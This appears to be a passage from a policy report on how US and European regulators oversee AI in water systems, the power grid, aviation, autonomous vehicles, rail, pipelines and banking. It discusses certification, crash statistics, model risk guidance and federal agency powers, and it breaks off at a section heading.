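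A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, and to write an emergency plan. It sets no minimum cybersecurity measures and doesn't cover smaller systems, which are most of the country's water systems. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic parts of the law.

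In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations sued, a court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

A House bill first introduced in 2024 would give the water sector its own version of NERC, with an industry organization writing cybersecurity rules for the EPA to approve. This could work for big cities, which have enough engineers to help write the rules and comply with them, but it is a poor fit for a town whose only operator works part-time. Such a town would probably benefit more from a pump that physically can't deliver a harmful dose of chemicals than from a rule requiring a report on its AI system.

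### Should AI have its own standards?

The screening example supports technology-neutral standards. The N-1 rule covers the AI model without new wording, and it would also cover whatever replaces the model in five years. Rules tied to a particular technology go out of date. NERC first filed the CIP standards in 2006, as Morgan Lewis points out, and utilities are still waiting for a version suited to cloud computing. NAES, a contractor to the power industry, argues for reviewing AI like any other tool that affects reliability, by asking whether its use is "governed, traceable, and reviewable".

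Supporters of AI-specific standards can reply that the neutral ones assume ordinary software. An auditor who sees the same version number on a server assumes that the program behaves as it did last year. That may be false for a model that a vendor hosts and updates, and Ampyx Cyber has warned about updates that leave the configuration record unchanged. NERC also requires control-room operators to pass an exam but has no equivalent for the model that advises them. Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification for AI agents, similar to the systems in aviation and car safety.

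The neutral approach seems better for rules about results, such as keeping the grid running after a failure, but some AI-specific rules about evidence would still help. NERC could require utilities to record the exact model version, repeat their tests after every update, and regularly run a conventional calculation on cases the model has cleared. Each requirement could be added to an existing standard, which might avoid another ten-year project. Without such evidence, an auditor may never learn about the missed failure in the screening example, because it leaves no trace unless that equipment breaks.

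## Transport: certification and permission to operate

A power company can start using a new AI model in its control room without asking NERC first, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft carries passengers. In this process, called certification, a regulator examines evidence about a design and approves it before use.

Under American self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a car meets federal safety standards, and no regulator has to agree before the car goes on sale. If a safety defect appears later, the manufacturer must recall the cars and fix them for free. A recall can work well for a faulty door latch, but it may come only after people have been hurt.

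### Tracing software to requirements

An airliner's manufacturer has to show that the design meets the FAA's airworthiness standards (Sovero, *Aircraft Certification*, 2026). For software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do and break it down into smaller requirements until a programmer can write code for each one.

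Suppose an aircraft must warn its pilots when it is too low and the wheels are still up. A system requirement might set the height at 500 feet, and a software requirement might say that the program compares the altimeter reading with 500 ten times a second. A few lines of code do this. An engineer can trace the requirement to those lines, and trace any line back to its requirement. A line with no requirement may do something unexpected. Testers also record which lines run during their tests, so they can see which they have missed.

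A neural network doesn't fit this method. It is a mathematical function with thousands or more adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training. An engineer can require a network to recognize a runway from three miles away but can't point to the weights that meet the requirement, because nearly all of them contribute to every answer. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can exercise every neuron in a network. A tester could therefore report 100 percent coverage after showing the network a single photograph.

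Aviation engineers assign software a design assurance level based on how its failure would affect safety, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concluded that no single certification method is sufficient at every level. Formal proofs, runtime monitors and limits built into a system's design each meet only some of the certification objectives.

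### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA set out its plans in July 2024 in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It wants to keep its existing regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. It expects those regulations to work for AI that is fixed after training, but accepts that the detailed guidance on tracing software does not work for it.

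The FAA calls a model that stays fixed after training "learned AI" and one that keeps changing in operation "learning AI". A manufacturer could certify a learned runway detector, collect photographs from real flights and use them to train a better version. The new version would need its own safety assurance, and the FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a manufacturer can update its model.

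An AI system that keeps learning in use would soon exist in too many versions for the FAA to approve each one. If aircraft based in Phoenix and Anchorage carried copies of the same detector, one copy would adapt to desert runways and the other to snow, and within weeks both would differ from the network the FAA had examined. The FAA would have to approve the learning process itself, which it regards as a research problem and has given low priority.

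The agency wants to gain experience with learned AI in uses that can do little harm. One early project came from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Its software suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. The pilot decides, so the software is only level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing that the network complied with the rules. The project shows that a network can fit into the existing process, but a wrong altitude suggestion is among the mildest failures in aviation.

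The roadmap also raises the question of why, in runtime assurance, a backup system that can guarantee safety isn't used all the time. The water tank described earlier suggests that a backup can be safe because it does less. The tank's simple controller could close a valve but couldn't fill the tank.

In 2024 the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years. It planned to draft general policy by the end of that year and to publish papers on particular uses in early 2026. In late September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

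### Learning assurance and the joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on the training process. It uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned steps that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in that process, and that the model performs well enough on unseen data. Since nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, EASA wants developers to trace the whole model to its data and training.

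The developer of a runway detector would first define the conditions in which it will operate, including the weather, the lighting and the kinds of airport. They would then show that the training photographs cover those conditions, that people labeled them correctly, and that the detector works on a separate set of photographs. EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model might do on new data. Finally, the developer would check that the network still works on the aircraft's small computer, since networks are usually trained on much larger ones.

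Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds another V for data and training, which makes a W. SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, use the same W shape in their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) reports that European regulators are expected to accept the standard as a way of meeting their rules.

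| | FAA | EASA | Joint standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Case by case, starting with low-risk projects | General rules first, then rules for each part of aviation | A shared development process |
| Emphasis | How the finished model behaves | Data, training, testing and explanations for users | Data, training, testing and installation |
| Initial limits | Models fixed after training | Models trained in advance on labeled examples; nothing at level A or B | Levels C and D only |
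| Status in late 2026 | Roadmap and project-specific agreements | Proposed rules | Draft |

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the joint standard pays too much attention to the development process. The agency would rather see measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its answers change when the input changes slightly. The objection is fair because a careful team can still produce a bad model. But at the highest level, regulators generally want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing can't come close to demonstrating a rate that low, so some of the assurance has to come from evidence about how engineers built the model.

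The two agencies also describe AI differently. EASA's middle category, which it has called human-AI teaming, covers AI that cooperates with people under their oversight. The FAA insists that AI can't be a copilot, because treating software as a colleague makes it unclear who is responsible for it. The European category needn't obscure responsibility if the rules name a responsible person. EASA (2026) warned other aviation authorities that putting a human in the loop is not enough.

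Neither the European rules nor the joint standard was finished by early December 2026. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March. The agency had not yet responded to them in September. That month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described its plan for another proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has extended its draft guidance to more autonomous systems, including some that would operate with no person present.

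The committee writing the joint standard began work in 2019. In August 2025 it aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of December 31, 2026, and still lists the document as a draft. Even if the committee meets that date, manufacturers will have no agreed standard for using a neural network in a level A function.

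### Self-certification on the road

Federal car standards cover equipment such as brakes, seat belts and airbags. They mostly assume a human driver, and none tests how well software drives. A company can therefore put driverless software in a car that already meets the standards without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The company may still need a state's permission. California, for example, requires permits for driverless testing and for carrying paying passengers.

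A car with no steering wheel or pedals may not meet standards written for human drivers. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 such vehicles per manufacturer each year. In April 2025, the Department of Transportation announced a policy of removing barriers to automated vehicles while continuing to collect crash reports, and NHTSA later said it would revise standards that assume a human driver. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill under consideration in early 2026, would raise the limit on exemptions and require developers to prepare a safety case, so that some evidence is produced before the cars go into service.

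Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and they must report the most serious ones within days. The reports help the agency find defects, and it can then investigate and press for a recall.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some of them drove past stopped school buses. The remedy was new software, which a company can send to every car remotely, much faster than it could replace a part. But an update may not solve the problem right away. The Austin school district had reported further violations after Waymo sent out an earlier fix.

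### 275 million miles

In 2016, the research organization RAND examined whether test-driving could show that automated cars were safe enough. Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109, by the formula for failure-free testing). *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

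Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time. Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, a fleet needs only about 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its injury rate is no higher.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and has almost certainly passed 275 million since. That doesn't meet RAND's test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo didn't cause that crash, but the national human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. A fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to pass. The national rate also includes rural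 roads and freeways, so it is a poor comparison for a service that drives mostly on city streets.

Waymo has published a comparison with human drivers in the five areas where it had driven most. The number of crashes expected from human drivers is calculated here from the crash reductions the company published.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
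| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA and takes the figures for human drivers from police records, excluding freeways. Many drivers don't report minor injury crashes to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to correct for an estimated 32 percent that go unreported. It also adjusts the human figures to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

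These choices are reasonable, but they affect the result. The estimate of unreported crashes is national and may be wrong for Phoenix or San Francisco. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall by about a third, from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, which is still far above Waymo's 0.67. The company makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything favors the human drivers, but it also leaves a crash out of the serious category until it obtains the police report.

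The Verge Today reports objections from safety advocates. One is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with no passengers to injure. Waymo replies that this is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, since an empty car can still hurt people outside it. Its figures support this reply, showing 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also objects that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the miles Americans drive each year. This argument is weaker because the number of crashes observed matters more than the share of national driving. The data include enough injury crashes to support a firm conclusion about injuries, but far too few deaths to support one about fatalities.

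Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and a peer-reviewed study of its first 56 million miles found similar results. That study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of streets. That evidence doesn't apply to other companies' cars, or to Waymo's cars in conditions they haven't driven in, such as heavy snow.

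### Rail and pipelines

Railroads are regulated more like aviation. After a 2008 collision in California killed 25 people, Congress required positive train control, which stops a train automatically before certain collisions and derailments. A railroad must submit a safety plan, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) must certify the system. For other new computer-based signal systems, the railroad must show with a high degree of confidence that the change won't increase risk.

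These rules don't mention AI, but they would cover an AI model that controlled signals. A railroad would probably struggle to prove that such a model was as safe as a conventional one, for the same reasons aircraft makers do. AI that looks for cracked rails in camera images is easier to introduce, because it can add to the inspections that FRA rules already require people to make. It is harder to decide whether a railroad that has the software should be allowed to inspect less often. A missed crack would then matter more, because people might not look at that stretch of track for several days.

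The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates the cybersecurity of major pipelines and railroads. It issued its first pipeline directives in 2021, after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the country. Operators must separate their office and control networks, restrict access, watch for intruders and report incidents. TSA approves each operator's plan. In November 2024, it proposed making such requirements permanent. The directives protect the computer that runs an AI model but set no standard for the model's accuracy.

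The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration regulates pipeline safety. Its control-room rules require operators to identify each month the safety-related equipment that has produced false alarms. This wouldn't reveal the failure in the earlier example, where alarm-sorting software labeled a real leak as a sensor fault, because the leak would be recorded as another false alarm. Random checks of dismissed alarms, like those suggested for the grid-screening model, could find such mistakes.

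### Approving a system that keeps changing

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) lists several limits of the RAND calculation, including that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks. The fleet drives only 20 million miles on each version, far short of the RAND calculation's 275 million. Its long record is then mostly evidence about how the company develops and tests its updates, and provides little evidence about the newest version.

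Injury crashes still give a useful warning. At Waymo's rate, each version in this example would have about 13. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 27, and the company would probably notice within the four weeks. Self-certification with crash reporting and quick recalls therefore works best for frequent updates when failures are common enough to count and each one does limited harm, although people still get hurt before anyone notices the pattern.

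This would be a terrible way to find faults in an airliner, a railway signal or a chlorine controller, where a bad update might cause no accidents for years and then kill many people at once. Approval before use is worth the delay for these systems, but it doesn't have to cover every version of the AI. A regulator could certify a Simplex-style monitor and backup in the traditional way and approve a plan for testing updates to the AI, as the FDA does for medical devices. The manufacturer would still have to convince the FAA that the backup could keep the aircraft safe, which is much harder than keeping a car safe because a car can usually pull over.

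Cars would benefit from part of this approach too. NHTSA could require companies to show how they test updates and to publish crash rates for each software version. Companies already enter the version in their crash reports, but they can ask the agency to keep it confidential, so outsiders often can't tell whether an update made the cars safer.

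## Finance: supervision of models

A bank can start using a new fraud-screening model without a government permit, which an aircraft maker would need for a new design. But regulators expect the bank's own staff to check the model before anyone relies on it, and government examiners then review how well the staff did so. Banks call this work model risk management. A bank keeps a list of its models, has people who didn't build them validate them, monitors the results, and limits how employees may use them.

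### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. Under this guidance, model risk includes both faulty models and good models used for the wrong purpose. The main remedy is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, don't depend on its success, and have enough influence to get it changed.

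In 2012, a JPMorgan trading unit in London began using a new, poorly reviewed model to estimate its possible losses. The modeler meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but a spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a rate that rose from 4 to 6 percent, the spreadsheet gave 20 percent instead of 40. The error understated the risk of positions that later lost more than $6 billion. The bank's internal inquiry found that its model reviewers had asked for little or no testing against past results.

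On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge and validation before a model's first use, but applies to fewer banks and models.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Banks of any size, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
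| Board of directors | Has specific duties | Not mentioned |
| A bank that doesn't follow it | Examiners could criticize the bank | No criticism for that alone |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The definition of a model is also narrower and no longer includes methods based only on mathematical theories, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes.

The guidance still covers a neural network that scores payments for fraud, because the network is neither generative nor an agent. It does not cover a language model that reads a customer's complaint and decides whether to release a blocked payment, although such a model is harder to test. The agencies explain in a footnote that generative and agentic systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI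 isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these systems out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date, not necessarily because banks can do without controls. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow "in the near future".

The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for everything that the government used to call AI. Examiners are to give more weight to what a system can do and what would happen if it failed than to how advanced it is.

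The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But it describes what examiners may ask, such as whether monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. State examiners have their own new list of questions, documents and risk tiers. This list could matter more for small banks, since state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

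### How guidance gets its force

The largest banks have teams of examiners assigned to them all year. An examiner can't study every model, so she might pick a few from the bank's list and read their validation reports. If a validator objected to something, she can ask the developers what they changed. If they changed nothing and can't explain why, the bank's process doesn't provide effective challenge, even if the report looks good.

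When examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal finding that the bank has to address. A bank that accumulates MRAs risks a lower supervisory rating, which can hinder a merger. Banks therefore tend to obey even informal criticism. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that such findings "often operate as de facto mandates" and can concern matters that barely affect a bank's health.

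The OCC and the FDIC have limited this power. Under a rule that took effect on November 2, 2026, they may issue an MRA only if a practice has broken the law or could reasonably be expected to materially harm the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make an observation, which the bank is free to ignore. The Federal Reserve similarly focuses on financial risk but hasn't written that focus into a rule, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). New findings had already begun to decline sharply, and PwC expects the rule to make that decline last.

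A fraud model that blocks thousands of honest customers might never meet the new test, because the harm would barely affect a large bank's capital. Rare failures are also a problem, because examiners may act before a loss occurs only if "objective facts" show that one is likely, and a model that fails once in ten years provides few of them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the limits because of AI-enabled risks.

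### Validating a fraud-screening model

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90 percent of the fraudulent payments but also blocks 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 50,895 | 9,949,105 | 10,000,000 |

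Fewer than 2 percent of the blocked payments are fraudulent, because there are almost 10,000 honest payments for every fraud and the model wrongly blocks about half a percent of them. Overall accuracy does not help in judging the model. The model classifies about 99.5 percent of payments correctly, but a program that never blocked anything would classify about 99.99 percent correctly.

A validator might start with the cutoff. Models like this usually give each payment a score, and the bank chooses the score at which it blocks a payment. If a higher cutoff caught only 80 percent of the frauds but wrongly blocked just 0.1 percent of honest payments, the bank would miss 100 more frauds and block 39,996 fewer honest payments, or about 400 for each extra fraud. If a missed fraud costs $500 on average, the original cutoff is worth keeping only if a wrongly blocked payment costs less than about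 $1.25. One call to the help line probably costs more than that. The bank could raise the cutoff, or text customers to confirm suspicious payments before blocking them.

The size of the frauds may also matter. If the 900 frauds the model caught averaged $100 and the 100 it missed averaged $4,000, the model caught 90 percent of the frauds but only 18 percent of the money.

The bank's count of 1,000 frauds comes mostly from customer complaints, so it may be too low. If another 200 frauds went unnoticed, the model caught 900 out of 1,200, or 75 percent. The bank also cannot be sure that a blocked payment was fraudulent unless someone contacts the customer. If it skips this step and retrains the model as though every blocked payment were a fraud, the new version will learn the old one's mistakes. A validator would want staff to investigate a random sample of both blocked and approved payments.

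The Federal Reserve's text also mentions "out-of-time" testing, which means testing a model on data from a later period than its training data. This is essential for fraud models because criminals change their methods. If a model is trained on payments from January to June, the bank should test it on payments from July and August before relying on it in September.

An average error rate can also hide who is most affected by the mistakes. Suppose 500,000 of the honest payments come from people sending money to family abroad, and the model wrongly blocks 20,000 of these payments. The error rate for this group is 4 percent, more than 12 times the rate for everyone else. The bank would need to find out why, and whether it was breaking anti-discrimination law.

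Finally, a validator would ask what else the bank plans to do with the score. Another department may want to use it to decide whose accounts to close, a purpose for which nobody has validated the model. Since about 98 percent of the payments the model blocks are legitimate, the bank could close the accounts of many honest customers.

### Reaching the AI vendor

Many banks buy such a model instead of building it, and the vendor may refuse to share its code or training data. The agencies still expect the bank to validate it. The bank can do part of this by running the model beside its old system for a few months, without acting on the model's output, and comparing both with what turned out to be fraud. This measures how well the model performs on the bank's own customers, without explaining how it works.

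Separate guidance from 2023 covers outside suppliers in general. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) notes that the guidance applies to software vendors and cloud providers, so it reaches AI vendors through their contracts with banks. In 2025, the association complained that agencies applied the guidance to AI inconsistently.

In September 2026, the agencies proposed a looser version of their third-party risk management guidance, also non-binding. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities but would no longer need a complete list of suppliers. They could leave out low-risk ones such as office support services. That would save pointless paperwork, but a bank might not notice when a supplier it left off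 the list adds AI to its product. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies are taking comments until December 16.

Small banks have little power over their suppliers. Most rely on a "core provider", a company that runs their basic account systems. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, according to regulators, these companies sometimes give banks little transparency. A community bank can ask for the test results of an AI feature, but if the provider refuses, the bank would struggle to move all its accounts to a competitor quickly.

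Bank regulators have a way around this problem that most other regulators lack. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, as though the bank performed them itself. The law clearly covers a company that processes payments, but it is less clear how far it would extend to the developer of a general-purpose model that the processor's product relies on. The regulator of credit unions lacks this power because Congress let it lapse in 2001.

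The European Union went further in November 2025, when its financial regulators named 19 technology suppliers as critical and put them under direct oversight. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

### One bank's risk and the system's risk

Model validation can make each bank safer but still miss a risk to all of them. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank should consider whether several of its own models share data or assumptions. The guidance doesn't cover whether other banks use the same model, which a bank could not easily find out.

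Suppose ten investment funds own the same bond. Each fund's model sells when the price has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by half a percentage point. Bad news then lowers the price by 2 percent. If the funds have different triggers, at 2 percent, 3 percent and so on up to 11, only the first fund sells, and the price falls by 2.5 percent in total. If all ten models have a trigger of 2 percent, all ten sell, and the price falls by 7 percent. A validator at any one fund would find nothing wrong, because selling after a 2 percent fall is a sensible rule for a fund that acts alone.

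Something like this happened in August 2007, long before today's AI. Several hedge funds that traded with similar statistical models lost heavily within a few days, probably because one of them had to sell quickly and drove down prices for the rest.

It is unclear whether AI will make such episodes more common. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that AI traders could take similar positions and amplify a shock. But Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee found some evidence to the contrary in a Federal Reserve working paper that year. They put language models through classic laboratory experiments on herding, in which each trader has some private information and can also see what others have done. The models followed the crowd less than people had, but they herded more when the researchers told them to maximize profit, as a trading firm presumably would. The experiments also didn't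 show what happens when thousands of traders take advice from one model, which can give them all the same bad advice even if none of them copies another.

In a survey that British regulators published in November 2024, a third of the AI uses that financial companies reported came from outside suppliers, and the three most common model suppliers made up 44 percent of those named. That same month, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from the largest economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI. In a follow-up in October 2025, it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked good data.

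People count on a second bank's card when one card is declined, but both cards could fail if the banks' fraud models come from the same supplier and receive the same bad update. American regulators discuss such risks in the Financial Stability Oversight Council, but a bank examiner looks at one bank at a time.

### Models that find software flaws

During 2026, bank supervisors began to worry less about banks' own models and more about the harm other people's models could do to banks. In May, the OCC reported that AI was making attacks faster and easier but was helping banks defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations.

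*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three leading American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months. These accounts come from unnamed people, and the executive did not make a forecast, but attackers do use AI against banks. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code in a hack on South Korean banks.

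The European emphasis on recovery seems right. A bank can't fix thousands of newly found flaws at once, even with help from the federal vulnerability clearinghouse, in which the Treasury has a role, so it has to assume that an attacker will sometimes get in. Through an industry program called Sheltered Harbor, many American banks already store a protected daily copy of customers' account data, so customers can still find out what they own if an attacker corrupts a bank's main records. Banks are also organizing among themselves, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has urged other corporate leaders to join an industry group on the risks of AI, according to Anand and colleagues.

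### Could other sectors copy the banks?

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). Much of the method would also work outside banking. A power company could list its models, including those it buys, and pay someone who didn't build them to look for faults, without first deciding whether the software counts as AI. In the earlier example of the model that screens 10,000 possible grid failures, a competent validator would soon ask how anyone knew the cases the model cleared were harmless.

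The usual objection to bank-style model supervision for water systems is that banks listen to validators because examiners return regularly. State inspectors visit most community water systems only once every three to five years, mainly to look at wells, tanks and treatment equipment. Bank supervision is also expensive. The OCC funds itself with fees from the banks it supervises, and a town of 2,000 people could not pay for anything similar. Without regular visits, staff could easily fill in a model list once and then forget it.

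The objection is strong for water but weaker elsewhere. For instance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and they could also inspect models. Even in finance, small banks have no resident examiners. They typically get a full examination every 12 to 18 months, and the 2026 guidance mostly leaves oversight of their models to the banks themselves.

A bigger difficulty is that banks see far more outcomes than utilities do. The fraud model in the example processes 1,000 frauds a month, so its validator can measure a decline within weeks, and the bank can release a payment that it blocked by mistake. The utility with 12 emergencies in 20 years has too few cases to measure a decline this way, and it can't undo a blackout. Validation of such systems should supplement hard limits on what the AI can do, not replace them.

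Small utilities might gain most from the power to examine suppliers, which gets less attention than any other part of the system. A single team could examine a vendor's chlorine-control software on behalf of every town that had bought it, and the vendor would find it harder to refuse a federal examiner than a part-time plant operator.

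## What the federal government can require of operators

A 1962 law lets federal examiners inspect a bank's software suppliers, but no similar law lets federal officials inspect the company that sells chlorine-control software to a town. Federal agencies have published plenty of advice about AI in critical infrastructure, but operators have to follow it only where a statute requires it, and few statutes do.

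### Four kinds of power

Suppose a town lets an AI system set the chlorine dose at its waterworks. A federal agency could advise the town to add an independent sensor, but the town could ignore the advice. If the agency had the power to demand information, it could make the town hand over its test results, but the town could keep running the system as before. If it had the power to set binding rules, it could require every waterworks to keep a manual way of setting the dose, usually after publishing a draft and considering comments. The most direct power is to order action, which would let the agency make this one town disconnect the system today.

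Any federal agency can advise operators, but it needs an act of Congress to do more. A court may still doubt the agency's reading of that act, as happened when the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to water inspections in 2023. The table shows what powers federal bodies have over private operators beyond giving advice.

| Body | Demand information | Set binding rules | Order action |
|---|---|---|---|
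| CISA | In narrow cases, and more widely under the incident reporting law | Only on incident reporting | No, only to federal civilian agencies |
| TSA and the Coast Guard, both part of DHS | Yes | Yes, on transport security | Yes |
| Lead agencies, under the 2021 law on their duties | No | No | No |
| Regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes | Yes, within their industries | Yes |

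The Homeland Security Act of 2002, which Congress amended in 2018 to create CISA, gives the agency a mostly supporting role. CISA warns operators about threats, studies risks that cross sectors and sends experts to operators that ask for them. It can issue emergency directives, such as an order to disconnect a vulnerable server, but only to civilian federal agencies like the Department of Agriculture, not to operators like dairies.

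If CISA finds a vulnerable device online that seems to belong to critical infrastructure and can't identify the owner, it can subpoena the internet provider for the owner's name. It can then warn the owner, who doesn't have to act on the warning. CISA also ran a regulatory program that required high-risk chemical plants to have security plans, but Congress let it expire in July 2023.

Other parts of DHS have more power over operators. TSA can issue directives to pipelines and railroads, and a Coast Guard rule on cybersecurity for ports and U.S.-flagged ships took effect in July 2025. These are security powers, so they are better suited to a port crane whose AI has been hacked than to one whose AI simply performs badly.

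A law Congress passed in January 2021 lists the duties of the lead agencies, called sector risk management agencies (SRMAs). They must provide expertise, assess risks to their sectors and support operators' risk management, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The law gives the agencies no new power over operators.

Some lead agencies are also regulators under other laws. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA can issue emergency orders when a threat to the water supply could seriously endanger health and state and local authorities haven't acted. It could probably use this power to make a town disconnect an AI system that was adding too much chlorine, but it couldn't make the town test the system before anything had gone wrong. The Secretary of Energy can give orders to utilities after the president declares a grid security emergency, but that law covers attacks and solar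 storms, not a forecasting model that fails by itself.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, and CISA can subpoena those that don't. The duty doesn't apply until CISA's final rule, which sets out who must report what, takes effect. CISA missed the law's October 2025 deadline for the rule and then aimed for May 2026.

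Even when the rule applies, the reporting law will not cover many AI failures, because it defines an incident as an unauthorized compromise of a computer system or its data. The town may have to report an attack that poisons the data behind its chlorine model, but a week of poorly disinfected water caused by drift in the model does not count as a cyber incident, even though just as many people may become ill.

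A president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers but can't create a duty for a private company without a statute. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22, from April 2024, made CISA the national coordinator for infrastructure security and called for minimum requirements on risk management. DHS has since told GAO that the government paused the memorandum's implementation for the review that President Trump ordered in March 2025. CISA and the lead agencies still have their duties to advise and assess because the laws of 2002 and 2021 remain in force, but work on the minimum requirements is paused.

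### The AI risk assessments

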